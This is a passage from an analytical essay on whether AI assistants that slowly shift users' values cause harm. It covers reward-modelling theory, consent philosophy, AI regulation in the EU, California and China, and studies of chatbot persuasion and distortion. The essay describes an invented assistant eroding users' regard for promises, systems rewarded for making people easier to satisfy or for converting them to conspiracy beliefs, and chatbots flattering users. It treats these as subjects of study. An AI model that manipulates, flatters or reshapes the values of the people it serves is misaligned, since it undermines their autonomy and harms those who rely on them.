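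Nguyen argues that values serve people well when they have adjusted them through experience. As a rock climber, he was miserable while he tried to climb harder and harder routes, and happy once he looked for elegant ones. Institutions design metrics so that strangers can count and compare things across many settings, so a metric can't be adjusted to fit one person's life. This drawback remains even if the person understood the metric and agreed to it. A person whose values are captured this way may still be wholehearted and energetic. Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, because the convenience may outweigh the drawback, and he is undecided about whether it also violates people's autonomy.

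He also describes a less visible form, in which people state the same values but apply them differently. An academic may still say she cares about truth while judging her articles by their citation counts. The assistant's users might likewise still say that promises matter, but count fewer things as promises.

But suiting the person who holds it is only part of what makes a value good. A Jamaican planter's belief in slavery suited his life very well. The rule that nobody may own another person came from outside, and it left him no room to adapt it to the needs of a sugar estate. An assessor who used fit as the only standard would therefore misjudge slavery, and might also rate the assistant rather well, since it offers no score to chase and adapts its advice to each user. This does not refute Nguyen, whose main concern is the well-being of the person or group that holds the value.

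An assessor could use a broader standard, such as human rights or expert opinion. Both would condemn slavery today, but expert opinion has a worse record in other areas. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so an assessor who trusted the experts in 1970 might have recorded its growing acceptance as a harm to society. People now disagree about religion and promises. Some of the assistant's users may have spent years doing favours they resented because they couldn't say no, and caring a little less might be an improvement for them.

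### A model in which values change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses the conflict between earlier and later selves mathematically. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system is in a state s, takes an action a, and reaches a new state s′ with a certain probability. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what people want and stays the same throughout.

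Carroll and colleagues propose a model in which a person's reward function can change. It depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′), and an action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. The same person in different cognitive states, or different "selves", can therefore score the same step differently, and somebody has to decide whose scores the system should add up. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the reward functions of all the selves the person could become.

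An example with invented numbers shows how much this decision matters. A user of the assistant can be strict or relaxed about promises, and she starts out strict. She has promised to go to two dinners. Before each one, the assistant can help her keep the promise, postpone the dinner or cancel it. Keeping a promise doesn't change her values, but postponing or cancelling makes her relaxed from then on.

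| Action | Score if she is strict | Score if she is relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 5 | 0 |
| Postpone | 4 | 8 |
| Cancel | −10 | 10 |

If the assistant maximises her initial values, it scores both dinners by her strict values and helps her keep both promises, for a total of 10 points. If it maximises her current values, it scores each dinner by the values she has when that dinner comes up. Its best plan is then to postpone the first dinner, for 4 points, and cancel the second, for 10 more because she is relaxed by then. If it maximises her final values, it cancels both dinners, which scores 20 by her relaxed values but would have scored −20 by her strict ones.

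The plan based on current values most resembles the invented drift. It starts with a postponement that she minds only slightly more than going, and by the time the assistant cancels something, she no longer objects. A developer could produce this plan by trying to please her at every step.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. In this example, if the strict and the relaxed user get equal weight, postponing both dinners is best, with 12 points. Keeping both scores 10, since she then never becomes relaxed. Postponing both remains best as long as the strict values get between an eighth and three quarters of the weight, so people who disagree widely about the weights can still agree on what to do. But this choice still makes her relaxed,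 and giving weight to a future self rewards the assistant for creating one who is easy to please. Averaging also assumes that five points mean the same to both selves, which philosophers dispute.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues examined eight answers to the question of which values a system should serve.

| What the system maximises | Main problems |
|---|---|
| Current values at each step | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
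| Final values | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial values | Can lock in values the person would have outgrown |
| Values as they would have developed without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Current values, with a ban on influencing them | May leave the system little to do |
| The immediate reward only | Can still influence people, and makes the system less useful |
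| One privileged set of values | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead people away from it |
| Improvements on inaction by the standards of every possible self | Often permits only inaction |

All eight notions of alignment either risk influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical. Serving a person's initial values can go wrong, even though it may seem the safest option. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

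The last notion in the table is the paper's own proposal, which avoids deciding which influence is legitimate. A system may influence a person only if every self that person could become would score the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. The user with two dinners would presumably have kept both promises on her own, so this rule excludes every other plan for her. The strict user's objection is enough to block a plan, and a conspiracy theorist's or a slave trader's would be too.

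The choice among these notions already affects real products. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to maximising current values, while chatbots trained on human ratings come closest to maximising final values, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If this approximate match holds, some developers already rely on the approval of the later self, a standard that a cult also meets if its converts come to approve of it.

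Planning less far ahead isn't a complete remedy either. A system that considers only the next step can't run a long campaign to change someone, but it can still choose clickbait, which raises interest now and lowers the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues treat any departure from how a person's values would have developed without the system as influence, even if training didn't directly reward it. The assistant's drift would therefore count as influence, even though nobody intended it.

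Their model gives some support to the case for exclusion. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he scores at −100 beforehand and at 100 once he believes. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step while he is his old self. By his current values, leaving him alone is better if the system plans two steps ahead, and converting him is better if it plans three or more. In another example with the same numbers, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch to exercise, which she dislikes until she has more energy. Many people would want to protect Bob but would be less sure about Diana, and a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

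An assessor therefore can't judge how severe a change is from people's preferences alone, even with complete knowledge of them, but other considerations may still help. People who distinguish Bob from Diana are probably thinking about whether the conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise is good for Diana, and the model leaves both out. It also can't directly represent a wish about how one's own values should change, such as wanting to change one's mind only for good reasons, so it can't properly test a process standard. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

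### Changes that may be noise

Another assumption of the model is that a person in a given frame of mind has definite values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how steady people's moral judgments are over up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight facts about each patient, including number of dependent children, past drinking and time spent waiting. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

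Participants gave a different answer around 6% to 20% of the time on average when they saw the same case again. They were least consistent about cases with strong considerations on both sides. Some gradually came to rely on fewer of the eight facts. They might have worked out what mattered to them or just been tired, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of people's choices can't show which. An AI system that had to act on these people's values would face the same uncertainty. Models trained on the least stable participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the most stable participants' choices.

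This makes it risky to say that any one person's values have been corrupted, since a difference between two answers may be neither corruption nor growth. It matters less for a whole population, because random switches in opposite directions largely cancel out, while the hypothetical drift moves everyone the same way. The study also tested laypeople's judgments of imaginary patients over a matter of days, and someone may waver about a difficult kidney case but have quite firm views on promises.

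### The moral progress objection

A critic could accept all this and still think it dangerous to classify changes in values as harms. A risk assessor in Liverpool in 1780 might have classified the spread of abolitionist views as a harm because it eroded respect for slave owners' property. Present values surely include mistakes too, and protecting them from change risks locking those mistakes in, which is why Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate change.

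The objection refutes the simple rule that any departure from existing values is a harm, but not the idea of value corruption, which requires a change for the worse by a standard the person had reason to accept. Newton was already a Christian when he captained slave ships, and had reason to accept that he should treat others as he would want them to treat him, though he didn't yet apply this to the enslaved people on board. By that standard, his later view was an improvement. But people can also disagree about which standards someone had reason to accept, and a planter would have said he had no reason to accept this one.

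It also helps to ask who else a change affects. The people Newton transported could object to slavery before anyone's values changed. An assessor in 1780 who asked them as well as the merchants would have learned something that comparing a merchant's old and new values could not show. Likewise, the assistant's users make promises to other people, and the friend who has cooked dinner can judge well whether the users' new attitude is an improvement.

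Asking other people can give the wrong answer, because the convert's parents may be heartbroken and still have no right to stop her. Someone who relies on a promise has a stronger claim than someone who only disapproves of a belief. But the friend may be using the assistant too, and after a few years she might not cook or mind being let down.

### Clear cases and uncertain severity

Premise 4 of the argument for exclusion is the weakest, because people who disagree about a standard's borderline cases can still agree about its clear ones. People who disagree about when evening becomes night still agree that midnight is night. Similarly, someone who rejects the Catholic's new faith and someone who shares it can both see that the gambler is worse off. If a companion app did to ten million people what the casino did to him, an assessor could call the result severe without having an opinion on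 religious conversion.

A critic might answer that assessors can already handle the clear cases under other names, treating the cult as manipulation and addiction as a public health problem. This is a fair point, and it means that agreement about the clear cases helps less in judging the assistant than in judging the gambler. The change in the assistant's users is borderline in most respects, and people who think about it carefully will probably keep disagreeing.

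A borderline change in values may not stay borderline if it continues. Nobody would call one month's drift a tragedy, but after ten years at the same rate, the average user would care less about promises than 99% of people did at the start. Many people who are unconcerned by the drift now would object to that. An assessor could therefore describe how bad that outcome would be and estimate its likelihood without deciding exactly where the harm begins.

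A risk assessment that leaves out a drift in values in effect treats its severity as zero, when the severity is actually uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate even if, as a critic could reply, the drift is as likely to be a liberation as a loss and the expected harm might well be zero. A drug that was equally likely to lengthen or shorten its users' lives by five years would also have an expected effect of zero, but no regulator would approve it for 100 million people without finding out more.

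The comparison with a drug is limited because a trial would show which effect the drug had, whereas even perfect measurement of the drift would show only how far people's values had moved. An assessor could still report the result under each standard separately. For example, they might rate the assistant's effect after five years as serious by the values its users began with, harmless by the values they have now, and unclear by the way the change happened. A company can't turn these ratings into a single threshold, but it could use them to decide whether to make the assistant less good at excuses.

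## What user consent does and does not settle

If the developer made the invented assistant worse at excuses, it would take away something that 100 million people chose and enjoy. Many would say this was none of the developer's business. Some might add that nobody can have harmed them, since they agreed to every conversation. The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* holds that you do no wrong to a person who consents. For example, a surgeon who cuts a willing patient hasn't assaulted her, and a boxer can't sue over a fair punch.

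In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may reason or plead with him, but not force him. Mill extended this freedom to conduct that affects others, as long as they take part with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

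In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that people usually look after their own interests better than officials would, so leaving them alone does the most good. The second is that choosing for yourself is valuable whatever you choose. Dworkin points out that the first argument creates only a presumption against interfering, because compulsion will sometimes do more good.

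In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg distinguished between two senses of harming people, setting back their interests and wronging them. In his view, an act is harmful in the way that justifies a criminal law only if it does both. If a man knowingly agrees to a risky investment and loses his savings, his interests have been set back, but nobody has wronged him.

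### Harm, wrong and the right to interfere

People who say that consent settles the matter may mean that it removes the harm, the wrong, or other people's right to interfere. Smoking shows that someone can accept the last two claims and reject the first. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year, including about 41,000 who die from secondhand smoke. You might believe that a tobacco company does no wrong by selling cigarettes to an adult who knows the risks, and that the government has no right to stop him from smoking. But if smoking kills him, it would be odd to leave his death out of the total because he chose to smoke.

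A risk assessor estimates how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Whether anyone is to blame and whether to forbid anything are separate questions. So a critic who wants her to leave out consented harms has to claim that consent removes the harm itself. That claim is hard to defend, because permission mostly changes what other people may do to you, not what happens to you. If you lend a friend your car and he wrecks it, you have lost the car even though he didn't steal it.

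The critic is right that consent sometimes determines whether something is a harm, but it covers only what the person agreed to. A tattoo forced on a prisoner is an injury, even if the same tattoo would be a decoration on someone who asked for it. A change in values may be more like a tattoo than like lung cancer, since how good it is for you seems to depend partly on whether you want it. But a woman who asked for a tattoo of a rose and got a snake has not consented to the snake. Similarly, the assistant's users asked for a way out of dinner and did not consent to the change in their values that came with it.

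Consent can also be evidence about harm. Mill writes that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at least endurable, to him". The strength of this evidence depends on whether people would have chosen differently if the thing had been bad for them. Suppose an assessor thinks the assistant's long-term effect on users is equally likely to be good or bad. If users could see the effect, perhaps 90% would accept the assistant when the effect was good and 30% when it was bad. Learning that a typical user had accepted it would then raise the assessor's confidence that the effect was good from 50% to 75%. If nobody can see the effect, 90% accept the assistant either way, and the assessor should stay at 50%.

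### The conditions of valid consent

Consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily, is competent to decide, and can change her mind.

The assistant does worst on information, because neither its users nor its developer know about the drift. This may excuse the developer, since a doctor can't warn patients about a side effect that nobody has discovered, but the users are still uninformed. Volunteers in a drug trial can validly agree to unknown effects if the researchers admit that the effects are unknown. The developer could tell users that long use might change what they care about. Users would probably give a warning this vague about as much attention as a cookie notice, and nobody can write a more specific one without measuring the drift.

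The assistant comes closer to meeting the requirement that consent be voluntary, because nobody forces anyone to use it. That could change if employers required it, or if so many people arranged their social lives through assistants that anyone who refused to use one would miss invitations.

Most users are competent adults, but Mill excluded children from his harm principle because he thought others must protect them from their own actions. If 5% of the assistant's 100 million users are under 18, even Mill would not treat the consent of those five million people as final.

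A user can withdraw in a few seconds by deleting the assistant, but her values won't necessarily go back to what they were, just as leaving a drug trial doesn't undo the doses already taken. On the figures used so far, the values of someone who quits after five years have already moved 1.2 standard deviations, and by then she is also less likely to want to quit.

Her approval after five years doesn't make up for what she didn't know at the beginning, because the drift, like a cult, helps to produce that approval. Dworkin compares parents' restrictions to a bet that the child will later see they were wise. A woman who is grateful at 30 for the piano lessons she hated at eight seems to show that her parents bet well, but the bet is fair only if they haven't fixed the result.

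### Small decisions and their sum

Agreeing to each conversation is also different from agreeing to the conversations' combined effect. *The tyranny of small decisions*, by the economist Alfred Kahn (1966), describes the general problem. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his main example, a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers. Many travellers took it only when they couldn't go by car, bus or plane, so the line didn't earn enough to continue. It closed in 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

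Kahn explains that the railway had to make one large decision, whether to keep the line, while its customers made only small ones, such as how to travel on Tuesday. If 100 consumers each choose x, the market produces X, which is 100 times x, but the same consumers might not have voted for X if asked. Kahn wrote that consumers can be victims of the "narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

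A user who talks to the assistant once a day makes about 1,800 small choices in five years, such as what to do about a dinner or a favour. She agrees to each one, but no one ever asks whether she wants to end up caring less about promises than 88% of people used to.

Kahn claimed only that people wouldn't necessarily have voted for the combined result of their small choices, and sometimes they would have. Nobody agrees to a whole friendship in advance, for example, but most people are glad of the friendships their small choices led to. So consent to each choice leaves open whether people would consent to the result. The developer could try to find out by describing the five-year result to new users and asking whether they would accept it, though people may predict their own reactions badly.

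Small choices can even leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Suppose each excuse benefits the person who makes it by 5 points and harms other people by 6 points in total, through wasted cooking and a slight loss of trust. If everybody makes one excuse and the harm is spread equally, each person gains 5 points and loses 6. Someone who stops making excuses while everyone else continues still loses about 6 and gains nothing. Every user might therefore sensibly keep the assistant while wishing that nobody had it, and their continued use would show only that they don't want to be the one person without it.

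### People who never agreed

Some of these harms fall on people who have never used the assistant. If a third of the population uses it and these users make promises to everyone alike, about two thirds of the promises they break will be to non-users. Users can't consent on behalf of non-users, however sincerely they consent for themselves.

Mill's principle protects users less here than it may seem to. He writes that a person who encourages someone else to rely on him, by a promise or by conduct, takes on new moral obligations to that person. The friend who has cooked dinner can appeal to such an obligation.

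A non-user who merely dislikes living among unreliable people has a weaker complaint than the friend, because Mill defined the region of liberty by direct effects. An assessor could count both his unhappiness and the friend's wasted evening as losses, but only the friend can also say that somebody has wronged her.

### The case for deferring to users

Defenders of consent can reply that these conditions are far too strict. People who emigrate, marry or read Tolstoy don't know how it will change them. If people could validly consent only to influences whose effects they foresaw, hardly anyone would ever have consented to an important one. Mill defends freedom of thought and feeling, and the freedom to plan a life that suits one's own character. He also argues that people must be free to advise others to do whatever those others are free to do.

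It can also be reasonable to defer to an adviser who knows better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. Someone who knows that guilt makes her say yes to everything might do well to let the assistant judge which favours she owes. If it judges better than she does, she may be learning from it even though her values appear to be drifting.

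Deferring to an AI's moral advice works only if the user can tell whether the advice is good. A patient can usually see whether a doctor's advice has cleared up a rash, but a user has to check moral advice against values that the advice may be changing. After a few years, a bad adviser might therefore look as reliable to her as a good one. This gives her a reason to check the advice with friends occasionally, though it doesn't make all moral deference foolish.

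The most serious worry is about who would override users' consent. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two common objections to interfering with people for their own good. One is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that it violates a right of autonomy even when it turns out well. Both objections seem especially strong when the aim is to protect people's values. A government with the power to shield adults from bad influences could decide that a religion or a newspaper was one. Mill thought that even a general system of state schools was "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another" and led to despotism over the mind.

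A developer with this power might not be much safer. If it discovered the drift and instructed the assistant to speak in favor of keeping promises, it would be deliberately shaping the values of 100 million people, which it had previously done only by accident.

Arguments from user consent are strong against withdrawing the assistant and stronger against secretly correcting it, but much weaker against studying what it does. The autonomy objection applies even when people's choices are bad for them, so anyone who makes it can hardly deny that people sometimes choose things that harm them. Users who learned about the drift could also consent to it properly, which they can't do now. Research does have drawbacks, because researchers would have to ask people about their values or read their conversations, and a published result would create pressure to act on it. A defender of consent could reasonably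 insist that researchers study only volunteers and tell them the results.

### Slavery and the unsafe bridge

Mill placed one clear limit on consent. He argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". A person's choices normally deserve respect because he is free to make them and because they are evidence of what suits him. If he sells himself, he gives up all his later choices in a single act. Staying a slave afterwards doesn't show that slavery suits him, because he can't leave.

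The assistant's users remain free to stop using it, and someone who cares less about promises can still consider whether she should care more. Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery applies better to a companion app that leaves a lonely man unable to get through an evening without it, because the app has damaged his ability to stop. Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, though he also accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to give up some freedom.

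Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, while it finds out whether it is (quoted in Arneson 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*). This position is called soft paternalism, while hard paternalism would sometimes override fully voluntary choices too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains soft paternalism with Mill's example of a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, you may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him.

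A soft paternalist could therefore interrupt the assistant's users to tell them about the drift, preferably early, but would then have to let them continue if they chose to. Mill accepted a similar measure, warning labels on poisons, because a buyer can't wish not to know that the thing is poisonous. Feinberg also thought a choice should have to be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. A notice that users barely read might be enough for one month's drift but not for five years of it.

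Nobody knows all the long-term effects of what they do, so an official could easily stretch soft paternalism by describing almost any choice as not fully voluntary. In a study of hard paternalism, Pope argues that Feinberg himself stretched the definition to justify interference that was really hard paternalism. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, is more sympathetic to interference and suggests that evidence of predictable human error raises doubts about Mill's principle. But a user who cancels a dinner she doesn't want to attend isn't obviously making an error. One way to prevent stretching would be to count ignorance against a choice's voluntariness only when it concerns effects that someone has measured and that users would probably mind.

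In practice, most measures would restrict the developer, not the user. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it limits the freedom of people besides those it protects, as a ban on making cigarettes would. Mill found such cases difficult when the person restricted profits from the activity. He thought people should be free to gamble, but he couldn't decide whether they should be free to keep a gambling house. He opposed banning the sale of alcohol, yet called the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified the state in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees.

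A developer that earns more when people use its assistant more has a similar interest. If a government required it to check how five years of use affected people, that would be a fairly mild guarantee by Mill's standards, and every user could keep using the assistant as before.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Some laws already limit how much a user's agreement can excuse. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has four conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

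1. Somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

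A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission recommends interpreting it narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

The ban can cover slow harms. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The Commission's guidelines add that psychological harm may build up without being immediately apparent, and that a harm's timing doesn't matter as long as it is reasonably likely to occur. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to influence people's feelings and opinions, makes them dependent on it, and may lead to suicidal behaviour. An app that is merely designed to be appealing falls outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

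Manipulation can be prohibited even if no one intended it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because human feedback rewards them. But it exempts incidental manipulation if the developer has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

The Commission's approach to consent is close to soft paternalism. A system could use subliminal techniques to teach someone a language if it was open about them and the learner freely agreed. But the Commission doesn't regard a choice as free if people are unaware of the techniques or their impact. The assistant's users don't understand how it might affect their behaviour, which the Commission says is necessary for an informed decision.

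The ban would still not cover the assistant, which uses none of the forbidden techniques. The assistant's harm also doesn't fit the Commission's definition of significant harm, which is a significant adverse impact on people's physical or psychological health or their financial and economic interests. The Commission further requires that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". The number of people affected can make a harm more serious, but apparently can't make up for a tiny effect on each person. So the ban can cover a slow harm but would probably not cover a diffuse one.

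When the Act was a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, urged lawmakers to extend "behaviour" to include preferences, because the two influence each other. The final article mentions only behaviour. In its guidelines, the Commission does discuss how values are shaped, most clearly for children, who may be unable to resist services that try to keep them dependent. Even for children, the harm it describes is physical and psychological.

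### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*, the law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity or customer service. It might therefore not cover the invented assistant, although an assistant that kindly advises people on their friendships isn't purely a productivity tool.

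*California § 22602* (2025) requires operators to make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would think it was. Operators must also have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. These duties apply before anyone is harmed, but only someone injured by a violation can sue, and they can recover at least $1,000 per violation.

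Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes the law's purpose as protecting users, especially minors, from being misled and from harmful content. Much of the law therefore supports consent by correcting one false belief, that the chatbot is a person. A user who knows she is talking to a machine can still change her values under its influence, and the operator would not have to report it.

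China's rules on human-like AI services come closer to treating a change in the user's life as a harm in itself. Five government agencies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. A Fudan University article on them lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks of such services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, and damage their real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace real social interaction or to control users' psychology. A provider can break these rules without anyone falling ill or dying. A separate ban on emotional manipulation does require harm: the manipulation must lead users to make unreasonable decisions that damage their legitimate rights and interests.

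Some of the duties protect the user's ability to withdraw. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind her after every two hours of continuous use how long she has been talking. When she asks to leave, it must stop immediately and not try to keep the conversation going. A provider must also submit a safety assessment when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences.

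"Excessive catering that damages real friendships" describes the invented assistant's behavior fairly well. But the assistant doesn't make its users emotionally dependent, and the rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that provide no ongoing emotional interaction.

The article that protects users' friendships also forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Chinese government's term for accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's version. It may give a Chinese user some protection against a chatbot that flatters her, but it also prevents her from choosing one that will discuss her country's history freely.

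## What studies of AI users can measure

Warnings to users, and rules like China's against damaging users' friendships, need evidence about what AI does to people. Since 2025 researchers have used software to classify more than a million real conversations, and have paid thousands of people to talk to chatbots under controlled conditions. These studies mostly measured what people believe, what they do, or how much they depend on the chatbot, and few measured what people value.

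### Signs of distortion in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors looked for conversations that could lead people away from the facts or from their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, she comes to believe something false, for instance that the forest is only scrubland. In value-judgment distortion, she has the facts right but is led to a view that isn't really hers, such as that economic needs should override the environment. In action distortion, she still wants to protect the forest but lets the AI write a public comment that doesn't say so.

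A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for distortion. A conversation has potential for value-judgment distortion if the user lets the AI make moral judgments for them. The potential is moderate if the user regularly asks for verdicts such as whether they are a good person, and severe if they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. In conversations with at least moderate potential, the researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written.

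| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but a rate of 0.01% would still mean 10,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that had 100 million. The potential for distortion was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude replied with verdicts like "toxic", and the users accepted them.

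Versions of Claude did the rating, so the researchers did not have to read private conversations. In tests, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The rates are therefore rough, as the researchers acknowledge.

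Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual value-judgment distortion, but they could count a case only if the user showed in the same conversation that something had gone wrong, for example by writing that they should have trusted their gut. A user who doesn't notice that her values have shifted won't express such regret, and one who notices a year later is unlikely to go back to the old conversation and say so. The result shows that users very rarely complain during the conversation, and the researchers warn against reading it as evidence that nobody's value judgments were distorted.

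The invented assistant, which slightly weakens its users' commitment to promises each month, would hardly register even as a potential harm. A user who asks how to get out of a dinner wants help with a minor decision and keeps the final say, so the request would count as mild at most under the rating rules. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so five years of daily use would be rated as 1,800 harmless requests.

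### The trend and the approval ratings

When Claude's users give a thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic keeps the conversation longer than unrated ones. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, which took place between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

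Several things could explain the rise, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart. More of the later conversations were about personal subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the sharp increase, but the increase took months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. People may also have sent less feedback about mistakes as Claude made fewer plain ones, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those with feedback. In that case, some of the rise would reflect only a change in feedback.

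Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with any of the three kinds of distortion potential than to the average conversation. Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still scored above average, but those involving distorted value judgments or actions scored well below it.

The researchers identified these cases partly by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. The study would not have counted anyone who was led astray and pleased about it. The low ratings therefore don't show that users can tell when an AI has led their values astray.

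Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distortion. When it chose the best of up to 32 answers, the rate of distorting answers changed little. This suggests that training with such a model might not make the problem much worse, but wouldn't remove it.

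### Persuasion, manipulation and flattery

Researchers need experiments to find out what a chatbot causes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Compared with the control group, people gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional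 fundraiser.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

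The follow-up is better evidence about slow change. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people rated their attitudes, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. So a single conversation can have a small effect on someone's attitudes for most of a year. But these are attitudes to policies, and someone can change her mind about a tax without changing her values.

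*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulation in public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues, and how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with those of people who had only read information cards. Measuring these separately is useful because a model can try to manipulate people and fail, or it can change their beliefs or behaviour without manipulative cues, as the invented assistant does. But the researchers looked for changes that followed an interaction with the model, so they could have missed a slow drift.

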